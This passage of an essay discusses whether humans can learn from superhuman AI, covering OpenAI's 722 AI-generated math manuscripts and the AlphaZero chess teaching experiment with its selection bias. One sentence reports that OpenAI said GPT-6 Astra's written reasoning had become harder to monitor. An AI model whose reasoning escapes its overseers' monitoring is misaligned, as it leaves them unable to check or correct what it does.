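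Mathematicians' early verdicts are less contradictory than they sound because they concern different things. One of the claimed results is that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros whose real part is greater than 7/8. This is much weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says that a human who had done this would instantly receive a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He is judging the result's importance, not how many people can follow the argument.

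Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes how a senior colleague of the writer tried to read the solution to one of his own favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". Tom's Hardware reports that other researchers found nonsensical explanations and formulas, as well as results that people had already proved. The independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

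None of this establishes that the mathematics is too deep for people, since a paper can also be unreadable because it is badly written or its argument is wrong. The manuscript on the zeta function was easier to approach partly because people had edited it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI states in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff helped to write the manuscripts and formalise the proofs for the ten results released in August, while the mathematical arguments were the model's. People can edit or formalise a proof without fully grasping why it works, but either task would be hard if the argument were meaningless to everyone involved.

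If each of the 722 manuscripts took two weeks to study, one expert would need about 28 years to study them all. Many experts can share that work, but a lack of expertise is a harder obstacle than a lack of time, because only a few people may know enough about any given problem to judge its solution.

Readers also have little information about how the model arrived at its ideas. OpenAI published shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups and did not publish the prompts. Some mathematicians complain that they can't build on a result if they don't know where it came from. More than two dozen Fields medallists had already warned in an open letter that the rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics. Complete records might help, but perhaps less than hoped, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had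 become harder to monitor.

### The selection problem

These observations share a bias that makes superior systems look more intelligible than they are. They include the ideas that people have learned from machines but usually miss the ideas that nobody can learn, because researchers cannot describe those well enough to count them.

The AlphaZero experiment has this bias built into its method. To reach a grandmaster, an idea had to correspond to a simple set of weights, and an earlier version of AlphaZero had to learn it from a few examples. These requirements were sensible for a study that aimed to teach something, but they mean that the grandmasters' improvement on eight of thirteen concepts doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The 97.6 per cent of candidates that the researchers discarded were probably mostly noise, old ideas and quirks of single positions.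 If they also included important ideas that are very hard to teach, the experiment would have had the same result.

The filter could also have worked against the grandmasters, because its student was a version of AlphaZero. An idea that suits such a network may not suit a person, and some of the discarded ideas might have been easy to teach to a human with a good diagram and a few sentences of commentary.

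In Go, the skill that people have not absorbed from programs is visible only as the remaining gap in playing strength. Some of that gap may come from ideas that no player has grasped, but programs also examine far more positions than people can, and ratings do not separate the two causes. Mathematicians may face a similar uncertainty with OpenAI's manuscripts. They will probably explain the clearest proofs first, and those will become the well-known examples of what people can learn from AI. Proofs that remain unexplained may be too difficult, too badly written or not interesting enough for anyone to spend a year on.

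Failures are hard to interpret even when researchers record them. Players showed no improvement on five of the thirteen chess concepts. Those concepts may be beyond human players, but the players saw only four solved examples of each, and the result on a single puzzle could erase a small gain. Schut and colleagues suggest giving players more time and letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it responds. If players then learned a concept they had missed, that would suggest the earlier teaching was the obstacle, but another failure would not show that the concept is beyond them, because a better teacher might still succeed.
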